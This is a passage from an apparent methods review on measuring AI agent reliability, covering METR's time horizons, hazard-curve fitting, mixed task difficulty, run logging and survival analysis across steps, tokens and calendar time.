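Du and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Their 30,000 hidden tokens filled about 23% of Llama's context window and over 90% of Mistral 7B's, so if the share filled determined the loss of accuracy, Mistral should have lost far more. But both models lost about half of their initial accuracy on a summation task and just under a quarter on school mathematics, and Mistral lost a smaller fraction on the other two tasks. Two models are too few to settle the question, and Liu's objection to hidden tokens applies here too.

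Other reported thresholds don't show whether performance depends on the share of the window filled or the number of tokens. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) finds a sharp drop for Qwen2.5-7B at 43.2% of its window, or about 55,000 tokens. With one model and one window size, the drop fits either measure equally well. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports declines between 50% and 100% of the window, depending on the model and the text.

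Models with the same context window can also perform very differently at the same context length. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares scores on a test of finding information among eight planted items. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro all have 1-million-token windows, but at or near 1 million tokens they scored 76%, 36.6% and 24.5% respectively. The software developer and blogger Willison reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-item test between 512,000 and 1 million tokens. Neither the number of tokens nor the share of the window filled can explain such differences, so β should be estimated separately for each model.

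For a single model, it hardly matters whether context fill is measured in tokens or as a share of the limit, because the share is just the number of tokens divided by a constant. But it does matter which limit is used. A model that reads 30,000 tokens reads the same text whether the scaffold's limit is 30,000 or 60,000, so the share of the scaffold's limit can't affect that call unless the scaffold tells the model how much room is left. It is therefore safer to log the number of tokens in each prompt. Anyone who knows the model's window can calculate the share later, while a log that contains only "80% full" becomes ambiguous if someone changes the limit.

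## Human working time as the measure

Human working time is the time a skilled person needs for a task. It comes from people who did the task without the agent, not from the log of a run. It is the unit of the *time horizon*, a widely quoted measure of AI progress from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks that it has a 50% chance of completing.

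### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated the first time horizons from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take 30 hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

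chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's human working time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. If β is 1, the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to this ratio, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

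A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a public tracker. Converting the horizon to real time therefore requires a separate measurement of the agent's speed.

### Errors in the human times

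METR pays contractors to attempt most of its tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The contractors have about five years of experience on average and earn bonuses for success and speed. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average is about 25% higher (METR, 2026). For tasks without a usable human time, METR relies on expert estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite behind its 2026 tracker. Most of the longer tasks have no measured times.

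Measured and estimated task lengths are both noisy. METR (2026) analysed its own modelling choices and found that 80% of single-attempt times fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. A task estimated at two hours could easily take 40 minutes or six hours.

Recorded human times for the longest tasks can be wrong in both directions. Some tasks look long only because somebody was unusually slow or guessed too high. But METR leaves out failed attempts, and people often fail at long tasks more than half of the time, so the recorded times come only from those who succeeded and are too short. METR estimates that correcting for random error could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, although it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that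 counting failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any one model's horizon.

The choice of whom to time can matter even more. On issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A horizon is therefore based on how long tasks take a newcomer, and a company that timed its own experienced staff would get a much shorter horizon for the same agent.

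### Where the measure stands in 2026

By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, the estimate fell to about 7 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days (METR, 2026).

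In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described these capabilities in November as "getting harder to measure". Their update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

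An hour of human work also isn't equally hard for AI in every field. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI, where work is messier than in a benchmark.

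### A clock that belongs to the task

The time a human needs to complete a task is the same for every model and scaffold, which makes it useful for comparing agents. A failing agent also can't change it. If an agent repeats one command a thousand times during a two-hour task, the task still counts as two hours.

The disadvantage of human working time is that it can't be measured partway through a run. If an agent ruins a two-hour task at step 7, the log doesn't show how long a human would have taken to get that far. Each run therefore gives only the length of the whole task and whether the agent succeeded. A survival curve on this scale comes from comparing success rates on short and long tasks, not from recording when each run fails.

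Open-ended work often has no human working time to compare against. Vending-Bench is an exception, because the pace of its human baseline implies about 27 hours of human work per simulated year. That figure comes from one person, and most deployments don't have even a one-person baseline.

It may also be unclear where one task ends and the next begins. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. By the same rule, a month of answering unrelated customer questions is a series of five-minute tasks. It counts as a longer task only to the extent that earlier answers, notes or orders affect later ones.

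### A constant or a falling hazard

Ord noticed that a constant hazard per minute of human working time described Kwa and colleagues' data about as well as their own curve did. The chance of success is then 2^(−t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon). Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, for example from 50% to 25%. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. A constant hazard would make sense if long tasks consisted of equal, independent steps.

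The people who attempted METR's tasks did not fit this pattern. Their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would have reduced it to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the average might mix people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves, whose hazard can rise or fall depending on the shape parameter k. For every model, k was below 1, so the hazard fell over time. Leading models had a k between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had a k of about 0.37. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton took the low human k to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later.

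The table shows what these shapes imply for three hypothetical workers with the same 50% horizon of one hour.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower k means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a lower k is therefore not simply better or worse.

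In that post of February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a Weibull curve has one more adjustable number and can't fit worse than a constant hazard. However, the evidence didn't favor the Weibull curve over METR's log-logistic curve, as each fitted better for seven of the models that Hamilton compared.

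### Tasks of mixed difficulty

In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Zhao argues that no such curve can show a falling hazard within a task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks makes a constant hazard seem to fall, as already described for hazards per step. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

The simplest case needs only one line of mathematics. Suppose every task has a constant hazard λ per human minute, but λ varies between tasks and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. An agent completes a task of t minutes with probability e^(−λt), and the average over all tasks is

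1 / (1 + t/h)

This is METR's curve with β = 1, the shape that roughly fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The hazard doesn't fall in any of the tasks, but treating the curve as the history of a single task gives a hazard of 1/(h + t), which falls by half between the start and the 50% horizon.

A hazard that rises within each task can also produce the same curve. Zhao's model gives all tasks a common Weibull hazard of shape k and multiplies it by each task's difficulty. A log-logistic curve with slope β is then compatible with any k of at least β. If β is 0.8, the hazard within tasks could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2). A fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and mixed difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

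METR's tasks vary in how hard they are for a model, even when they take people a similar amount of time. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If all these tasks were equally hard for GPT-5, it would have solved nearly all of them on some attempts and failed on others.

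### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on each task helps separate the two explanations. If the runs are independent, the chance that two both succeed is the square of the chance that one does, which corresponds to doubling the cumulative hazard. With a constant hazard, this is the same as doubling the task length, so two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. With k = 2, they should both succeed as often as one run of an 85-minute task, because doubling the cumulative hazard multiplies the length by only 2^(1/k), or 1.41.

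For an agent with β = 0.8, two runs at the 50% horizon both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. Strong agreement between runs thus points to a rising hazard. Runs agree when tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and mixing such tasks flattens the overall curve. Success on each task must therefore decline steeply with length for the overall curve to be as steep as it is.

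Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's runs, an earlier one with 170 tasks and a later one with 228. The table shows how many leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) have a 95% interval for k entirely above 1.

| Runs compared | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
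| All pairs, only tasks that people completed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks with estimated times | not available | 0 of 6 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Zhao's estimate corresponds to a k of about 1.9 (interval 1.1 to 3.4) with all pairs included. With only pairs from different batches, k is about 1.8 and the interval is 0.95 to 3.6, which no longer excludes a constant hazard (k = 1). No model's interval lay entirely below 1. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence against one.

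The result in the later release depends on how METR obtained the human times. Across all eligible models, the typical k was about 1.5 for the whole suite, 1.3 for tasks that people completed and 1.0 for tasks with estimated times. Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, which explains part of the loss in the table. But both subsets gave a lower k than the whole suite, so combining the two kinds of task may have raised the estimate. Zhao lists this combination and errors in the human times as possible causes of the high values, but doesn't settle on either. Purely random errors in the times would make k look too low, so they can't have produced the high values.

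The method also needs runs of the same task to be independent. Runs launched together may share a faulty server and fail together, which would look like a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this problem unless a fault affects every batch. Zhao's test for correlated failures would usually miss a moderate correlation. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that the overall curve is log-logistic and that METR's decisions to rerun tasks didn't depend on their difficulty. The published runs can't confirm these assumptions. AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding. Zhao reports having checked their work, but nobody has yet replicated the result.

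### The prefix assumption

Even a perfect estimate of k would describe what happens during a task only if a task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one, which Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*. If it holds, an agent's results on 30-minute tasks show how it would be doing half an hour, in human time, into a four-hour task. METR's data can't test the assumption because each task has only one length.

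The first ten minutes of an eight-hour project may not resemble a complete ten-minute task. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An eight-hour project may also require a plan that only becomes useful hours later.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI models and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under the prefix assumption, agents would almost stop failing between minute 2 and minute 30 of a long task and then start again. More plausibly, human time is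 a poor guide to difficulty in that range.

Without the prefix assumption, a k above 1 means only that an agent's failures increase more than proportionally with human time. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard for each fact that it must keep consistent with the others, and a two-hour task contains four times as many such facts as a one-hour task. Its cumulative hazard then grows as the square of human time, which gives k = 2. The hazard per hour rises because the second hour contains three times as much risky work as the first, even though the agent doesn't get worse as it works. Similarly, the hazard can appear to fall if difficulty grows more slowly than human time.

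An experiment to decide between these explanations has to observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao proposes nested prefixes, where each shorter task is the opening part of a longer one, with repeated runs of each. A researcher could take a four-hour task, time people on each stage and add checks after one, two and four hours of human work. If 90% of an agent's runs pass the first check and the hazard is constant, 81% should pass the second. A lower figure means the hazard per human minute rises within this task.

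To find out why the failure rate rises, a researcher could start a fresh agent at the one-hour mark with a correct first hour of work already in place. If it fails as often during the second hour as agents that did the first hour correctly themselves, the second hour is harder, and the rise comes from using human working time as the scale. If it fails less often, something about the earlier work or the longer history is making the agent worse. Zhao also suggests inserting errors on purpose to measure how often agents recover.

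Such tasks are hard to build. METR chooses work that doesn't split into independent pieces, such as debugging in which each fix reveals a new problem. An agent may also work in a different order from a person and reach the two-hour check with half of the second hour's work done but part of the first hour's missing.

### The 99% horizon

The dispute over curves matters most for work that requires high reliability. Ord notes that on Hamilton's fits, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter with the Weibull curve than with the log-logistic one. He finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible a priori, but considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

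The gap between the two curves' 99% horizons depends on the success rates at which the curves are matched. A log-logistic curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of one hour has a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. A Weibull curve that matches it at 50% and 80% success has a 99% horizon of 20 seconds, while one that matches it at 50% and 20% has a 99% horizon of about 3 seconds. Data from the middle of the curve can therefore leave the 99% horizon uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

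For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard would put the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes. METR's log-logistic fit, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, implies about 20 seconds, and its Weibull fit implies about 8 seconds. A manager who wanted at most one failure in a hundred could hand over ten-minute jobs under the constant hazard, but almost nothing under either METR fit.

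Failures on very easy tasks strongly affect these figures. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell despite the better record because the fitted curve became steeper.

More data could settle the question, but a large amount is needed. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with mistakes in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very high reliability would take more than 10,000 tasks.

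## Recording runs on every clock and testing which one fits

Measuring human working time requires people, but a log can supply every other clock if the scaffold records the right fields while the agent runs. A researcher needs the reading of every clock at the moment the failure began, which may be long before the run ended, so totals at the end aren't enough.

### What to log

| Field at every step | What a researcher can calculate from it |
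|---|---|
| Identifiers of the run, the agent and any parent agent | Steps, including those of sub-agents |
| Start and end time of each model call and tool call | Real elapsed time, active time |
| Input tokens (cached and uncached), output tokens, reasoning tokens | Processed tokens |
| Length of each tool result and each message from a person | New tokens, together with the output |
| Prompt length, memory limit, any compaction | Context fill, number of compactions |
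| Simulated date and time before and after the step | Simulated days, skipped days |
| Tool calls, and any change to an outside system | Tool calls, outside changes |
| Outside events, such as customer requests | Assigned work |

The count of new tokens is the easiest to lose. While the history only grows, the count is the difference in length between one prompt and the next. A compaction shortens the prompt and breaks this calculation, so the count can then come only from the length of each message.

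The scaffold should also record, once per run, the task, the model and scaffold versions, the settings, any limit on steps, tokens or time, and what ended the run. The last item matters because a crash can look like an ordinary mistake to anyone who sees only the final answer. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents under a lead agent. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

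### When to stop counting

*Exposure* is the amount of use in the denominator of a failure rate. For a failed run, exposure on every clock should stop at the step where the trouble began. A run that finishes its work, or is still working properly when observation ends, is censored, and all of its exposure counts.

Wang and colleagues used a workable rule to find that step. They looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, and their annotator had to name a specific step or line so that others could check it. The visible symptom came much later, after a median of 67% of the run's length.

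Finding the onset involves judgment. The AI annotator rated its confidence as high for 38 runs, medium for 55 and low for 2. It is safer to record the earliest and latest plausible steps and repeat the analysis with each.

Another option is to treat the onset as a range. Duchesne recounts how Kordonsky and Gertsbakh studied cracks where the wing joins the fuselage on 16 aircraft. Engineers found the cracks only at inspections, so nobody knew exactly when each had appeared. Kordonsky and Gertsbakh fitted failure curves to the ranges, once in flight hours and once in landings. Flight hours gave the lower coefficient of variation with all three types of curve they tried. This suggested that engine vibration, rather than the stress of landing, caused the cracks.

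### Making the clocks disagree

If every run uses 10,000 tokens per step, steps and tokens are proportional, and no amount of data can show which one fits failures better. Duchesne met this problem with data on the days and miles at failure of 40 locomotive motors. The motors had all worked at roughly the same pace, so a straight line through the origin relating miles to days explained 97.6% of the variation in mileage. Duchesne's 95% interval for the weight of miles relative to days covered almost the whole range from no weight to all of it.

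To estimate the weight in a weighted sum of two clocks precisely, a researcher should vary the usage rate on purpose rather than rely on more runs. In Duchesne's simulations, 100 units with similar usage were far too few for a precise estimate. In the metal-fatigue experiment described below, 30 specimens gave a fairly precise one because their usage differed greatly.

| Setting to vary between runs | Clocks that it separates |
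|---|---|
| Memory limit | Processed tokens from steps |
| Length of tool results | New tokens from steps |
| Pauses between steps | Real elapsed time from steps and tokens |
| Orders or customers per simulated day | Simulated days from steps |
| Tool calls allowed per reply | Tool calls from steps |

These settings can also change how reliable the agent is. Suppose that runs last 100 steps on average with a 10,000-token memory and 50 with a 20,000-token memory. Failures may depend on the number of tokens processed, or the larger memory may confuse the agent. Testing a 40,000-token memory helps to distinguish these explanations. Runs should last about 25 steps if failures depend on tokens processed, but if they still last 50, tokens are the wrong clock.

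Every setting also needs the same mix of tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Across tasks, an agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones. When different agents' runs on the same task are compared, the failed runs tend to be shorter. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that task difficulty confounds the comparison across tasks. The comparison between agents may also be confounded, since better agents may simply work for longer. Randomly assigning the same agent and task to different settings avoids both problems.

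Varying the scaffold is better than varying the model, because Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents with the same model succeeded and failed on the same tasks far more often than agents with the same scaffold. Switching scaffolds can also greatly change the usage rate. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports an average of 23,000 tokens per run for the scaffold AutoCodeRover and about 1.2 million for OpenHands. But these two scaffolds also organise the work differently, so changing the memory limit within one scaffold gives a cleaner comparison.

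### Three tests on six runs

Suppose a researcher runs one model six times across two scaffolds, and every run ends in failure. Scaffold A has a short memory and processes 10,000 tokens per step, while scaffold B processes 40,000.

| Run | Steps at failure | Processed tokens at failure |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80 | 0.8 million |
| A2 | 100 | 1.0 million |
| A3 | 120 | 1.2 million |
| B1 | 85 | 3.4 million |
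| B2 | 100 | 4.0 million |
| B3 | 115 | 4.6 million |

One test is to find the clock on which lifetimes vary least. The coefficient of variation is about 0.16 in steps and 0.68 in tokens, which favors steps. The test is quick but needs care when some runs haven't failed, because leaving those runs out removes the longest lifetimes, and treating the end of observation as a failure makes their lifetimes too short.

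Lifetimes shouldn't depend on the usage rate if the time scale is ideal, so another test is to check whether they do. Both scaffolds last 100 steps on average, but A averages 1 million tokens and B averages 4 million, and even B's shortest run used almost three times as many tokens as A's longest. With more runs, a rank test can check this systematically by putting all the lifetimes in order and testing whether one scaffold's runs cluster at one end. Only the order matters, so squaring every step count wouldn't change the result. Duchesne's simulations favored a rank-based method over the alternatives, partly because it handles censored runs easily.

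A graph can show the same thing, with steps on the horizontal axis, tokens on the vertical axis and a line joining the two scaffolds' median failures. Here the line is vertical, at 100 steps. It would be horizontal if failures followed tokens, and would slope downwards if both mattered. Duchesne also recommends plotting lifetimes on a proposed clock against as many features of usage as possible, because any trend counts against the clock. For an agent, these features could include the memory limit, the pace and the number of compactions.

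The most practical test is to leave one scaffold out and predict its failures from the other's failure rate. Scaffold A had 3 failures in 300 steps, or 0.01 per step. B also took 300 steps, so A's rate per step predicts 3 failures for B, the number observed. A had one failure per million tokens, and B used 12 million tokens, so A's rate per token predicts 12 failures for B. B's rate per token predicts 0.75 failures for A, which had 3.

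An average rate can mislead if the two scaffolds' runs cover different stages. If the researcher had stopped B's runs at step 50, A's average rate would have predicted 1.5 failures in those 150 steps, although none of A's runs failed before step 80. A's cumulative hazard is safer to use. Each failure adds one divided by the number of runs still going, so the curve is at 1/3 from step 80 and 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83, from step 100. Adding the curve's values at the steps where B's runs ended gives 0.33 + 0.83 + 0.83, a prediction of 2 failures against the 3 observed. In tokens, A's curve ends at 1.2 million, when its last run failed, and all three of B's runs were still going at that point.

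### Combining two clocks

Failures may depend on both measures, as with the agent whose hazard had one part per step and another per day. A researcher can then try steps + w × tokens and find the weight w that gives the lowest variation. In the six runs, the best weight is about 0.4 steps per million tokens. At that weight, B's 40,000 tokens add less than 2% to each step, so the combined clock is nearly the same as the step count. With only six runs, however, the weight is uncertain, and a t-test on the logarithms of the lifetimes gives a rough 95% interval from below zero to about 20 steps per million tokens. At the upper end, each step in B would count as 1.8 steps and each step in A as 1.2.

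Duchesne's analysis of metal fatigue is a real case in which a combined clock worked. The data, from Kordonsky and Gertsbakh, describe 30 steel specimens in six groups of five. A machine loaded each specimen with alternating blocks of low-stress and high-stress cycles until it failed. The mix ranged from about one high-stress cycle per 20 low-stress ones to 18 high-stress cycles per low-stress one. The lowest variation came from

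low-stress cycles + 6.77 × high-stress cycles

One high-stress cycle therefore did about as much damage as 6.77 low-stress cycles (95% interval 4.99 to 8.77). Four other estimation methods gave weights between 6.59 and 6.97. The following comparison uses the raw data in the thesis.

| Clock | Coefficient of variation | Range of the six group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stress cycles | 1.13 | 3,400 to 316,000 |
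| High-stress cycles | 0.41 | 16,000 to 64,000 |
| Combined | 0.21 | 366,000 to 475,000 |

Measured in low-stress cycles, the longest-lived group lasted over 90 times as long as the shortest-lived, but only 1.3 times as long on the combined clock.

Duchesne also tried a clock that multiplies powers of the two counts. Specimens with a balanced mix seemed to last longer on it than those with a very uneven mix, which is evidence against that clock. Yet the standard plots for checking a Weibull or lognormal curve looked just as straight as on the better clock, so a failure curve can fit well even when the clock is wrong.

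A combined clock can be wrong even when its weight is estimated precisely. Duchesne examined 49 aluminium specimens under seven loading programs. The best weight for a high-stress cycle was about 11.5 or 24.2, depending on which cycles counted as high-stress. With either weight, lifetimes on the combined clock still differed between programs. If the clock had been right, differences that large would have arisen by chance in about 1% of experiments with one weight and 0.3% with the other. Duchesne suspects that the two cycle counts left out something relevant to failure. The independence test is therefore worth repeating after the weight has been chosen, preferably on new runs.

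### Hazards that vary over two clocks at once

A combined clock assumes that one formula can merge the two measures. With enough data, a researcher can drop this assumption and estimate a separate hazard for every combination of readings. *Smooth hazards with multiple time scales* (Carollo, Eilers and colleagues, 2023) splits a graph with one clock on each axis into small rectangles and divides the number of failures in each by the exposure there. Most rectangles contain few failures, so the method also smooths the estimates by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring rectangles.

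They applied it to 461 patients whose colon cancer had returned, of whom 409 died during the study. One clock was the time since the patient entered the trial, and the other was the time since the cancer returned. The risk of death after recurrence peaked highest among patients whose cancer returned early. An estimate based only on time since recurrence averaged early and late recurrences together, so it didn't show this difference.

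The method requires both clocks to run at the same speed and differ only in when they start, which rules out pairing steps with tokens. An agent's steps since the start of the run and steps since the last compaction meet this condition because both advance by one at every step. Analyzing failures on these two clocks could show whether agents are most likely to fail just after a compaction, and whether this changes late in a run.

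A researcher can split each run's record wherever it enters a new interval of steps or tokens, then fit a Poisson regression, the standard model for counts of events. *Modelling multiple time-scales with flexible parametric survival models* calls this approach established and powerful. However, it unrealistically assumes a constant hazard within each interval, and it takes a lot of computation on large datasets.

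Both methods need far more data than the three tests do. Carollo and colleagues tested theirs on simulated samples of 300 to 1,000 individuals, although they don't consider 300 a strict minimum. They also warn against relying on estimates for regions with no data. In the six-run example, A's runs follow one line on the graph and B's follow another, so the hazard between the lines is unknown.

*TwoTimeScales* (Carollo, Eilers and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for this analysis, with worked code. The data must include, for each run, the difference between the two clocks, the reading when observation ended, and whether the run failed. *Competing risks models with two time scales* (Carollo, Putter and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several kinds of failure, each with its own hazard. This would suit an agent that can fail through either expired logins or destructive commands.

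### Comparing likelihoods

Statistical software often ranks models by *likelihood*, a measure of how probable the observed data are under a fitted model. For a failure at an exact time, the likelihood is a probability per unit of the clock, so it depends on the unit. Fitting a constant hazard to the six runs gives these log-likelihoods, where higher means a better fit.

| Clock | Uncorrected | Converted to steps |
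|---|---|---|
| Steps | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Millions of tokens | −11.5 | −35.0 |
| Thousands of tokens | −52.9 | −35.0 |

Without a correction, tokens appear to fit better than steps when the researcher counts them in millions and worse when the researcher counts them in thousands. Multiplying each failure's probability per token by the usage rate at that moment, in tokens per step, converts it to a probability per step and corrects the problem. On the log scale, this adds the log of the usage rate for every failure. Censored runs need no correction because they contribute a survival probability, which has no unit. Duchesne includes the same conversion factor in the likelihood and suggests using an approximation, such as the run's average usage rate, if the run's records don't include the rate at the time of failure.

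After the correction, steps lead by only 1.3, so the data are about four times as probable with steps as with tokens. The lead is small because a constant hazard fits the lifetimes poorly on both clocks. The lifetimes bunch around 100 steps, whereas a constant hazard would produce many very short and very long runs. With a lognormal curve, which can describe bunched lifetimes, steps lead by 9.5, so the data are about 13,000 times as probable with steps as with tokens. The choice of curve can therefore matter as much as the choice of clock, so it is worth comparing the clocks with more than one curve.

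### How the tests can mislead

A constant hazard gives a coefficient of variation near 1 even on the ideal clock, so a value near 1 doesn't show that a clock is wrong. Suppose both scaffolds had a constant hazard of 0.01 per step. With equal numbers of runs from each, the coefficient would be 1 in steps and about 1.3 in tokens, a much smaller gap than in the six-run example. An estimate from 20 such lifetimes has a standard error of about 0.2, so the wrong clock could easily have the lower estimated coefficient.

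No test can settle much with only a few failures. With three runs per scaffold, all of one scaffold's lifetimes will exceed all of the other's by chance in 10% of experiments, and no rank test can give stronger evidence than that. With five runs each, the figure is 0.8%. The gap between 12 predicted failures and 3 observed is also weaker evidence than it looks, because A's rate is estimated from only three failures. If both scaffolds had the same constant hazard per token, B's three runs would still use at least four times as many tokens in total as A's three about 6% of the time.

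When hazards are constant, the uncertainty in the ratio of two failure rates depends almost entirely on the number of failures, so extra runs that don't fail barely reduce it. With 3 failures for each rate, a 95% interval extends about a factor of 5 in either direction. With 20 the factor is about 1.9, and with 50 it is about 1.5.

A clock can appear to fit well only because the failure itself advances it. Suppose three agents get into trouble at steps 20, 60 and 150, and each then loops until the scaffold stops it at step 200. If the researcher dates the failures to the end of the run, every lifetime is 200 steps. The coefficient of variation is then zero and steps look like a perfect clock, but the lifetimes reflect only the scaffold's limit. If the researcher dates the failures to their onset, the coefficient is 0.87. A count of repeated error messages would also have a coefficient of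 zero at the end of the run if the scaffold stopped every run after ten of them.

No standard correction for this exists, because failing agents don't all behave alike. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the scaffold and the set of tasks. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, failed runs used more tokens than successful ones in the scaffold RepairAgent, but successful runs used more input tokens in OpenHands. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) adds that short successful runs may reflect efficient searching, early termination or a low step limit. Before trusting a result, a researcher should check whether the best-fitting clock still fits best when failures are dated to their onset, and whether many runs ended at a limit.

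### What a published failure rate should state

Other people can convert a failure rate to their own clock only if the publication includes the following:

1. The number of runs, the number of failures and how the other runs ended.
2. What counted as a failure, and whether the researchers dated it to its onset or its discovery.
3. Total exposure in steps, new tokens, processed tokens, active hours and elapsed time, with the definition of a step.
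4. The usage rate in each group of runs, such as steps per day and tokens per step.
5. The model, the scaffold, the memory limit and any limit on the length of a run.
6. How the hazard changed during the runs.

An entry might read: "12 failures in 40 runs, each dated to its onset, over 24,000 steps, 48 million new tokens, 720 million processed tokens, 133 active hours and 80 agent-days." A reader can then calculate 0.0005 failures per step, 0.25 per million new tokens, 0.017 per million processed tokens, 0.09 per active hour and 0.15 per agent-day. The reader can also use the failure count to estimate how uncertain these rates are. With 12 failures and a constant hazard, a 95% interval runs from about 0.00026 to 0.00087 failures per step.

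The sixth item matters because an average rate doesn't show whether failures came early or late, whereas survival probabilities at several points would. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* also reports the *restricted mean survival time*, the average number of steps a run survives, counting only steps up to a chosen limit. With a limit of 100 steps, it is 93 for scaffold A and 95 for scaffold B. Unlike an average rate, it doesn't require the hazard to be constant, but it doesn't cover failures after the limit.

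Researchers can avoid most of these choices by releasing a file with one line per run, listing the settings, the reading of every clock at onset and at the end, and the outcome. Others can then repeat the tests, including on clocks the original researchers didn't consider.

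## Forecasting weeks of real operation

An agent that gets no work for a month takes no steps, but in that time its login may expire and a supplier may redesign its order form. A forecast for a real deployment therefore needs a failure rate per step, a failure rate per day and an estimate of how many steps the agent will take. A test of a few hours can measure the rate per step fairly well, but it gives almost no information about the rate per day.

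### Activity failures and calendar failures

An *activity failure* comes from something the agent does, such as running a destructive command or ordering the wrong goods. A *calendar failure* comes from a change that would have happened even if the agent had done nothing, such as a credential expiring, a website changing its interface, or a manager sending new instructions that conflict with the old ones.

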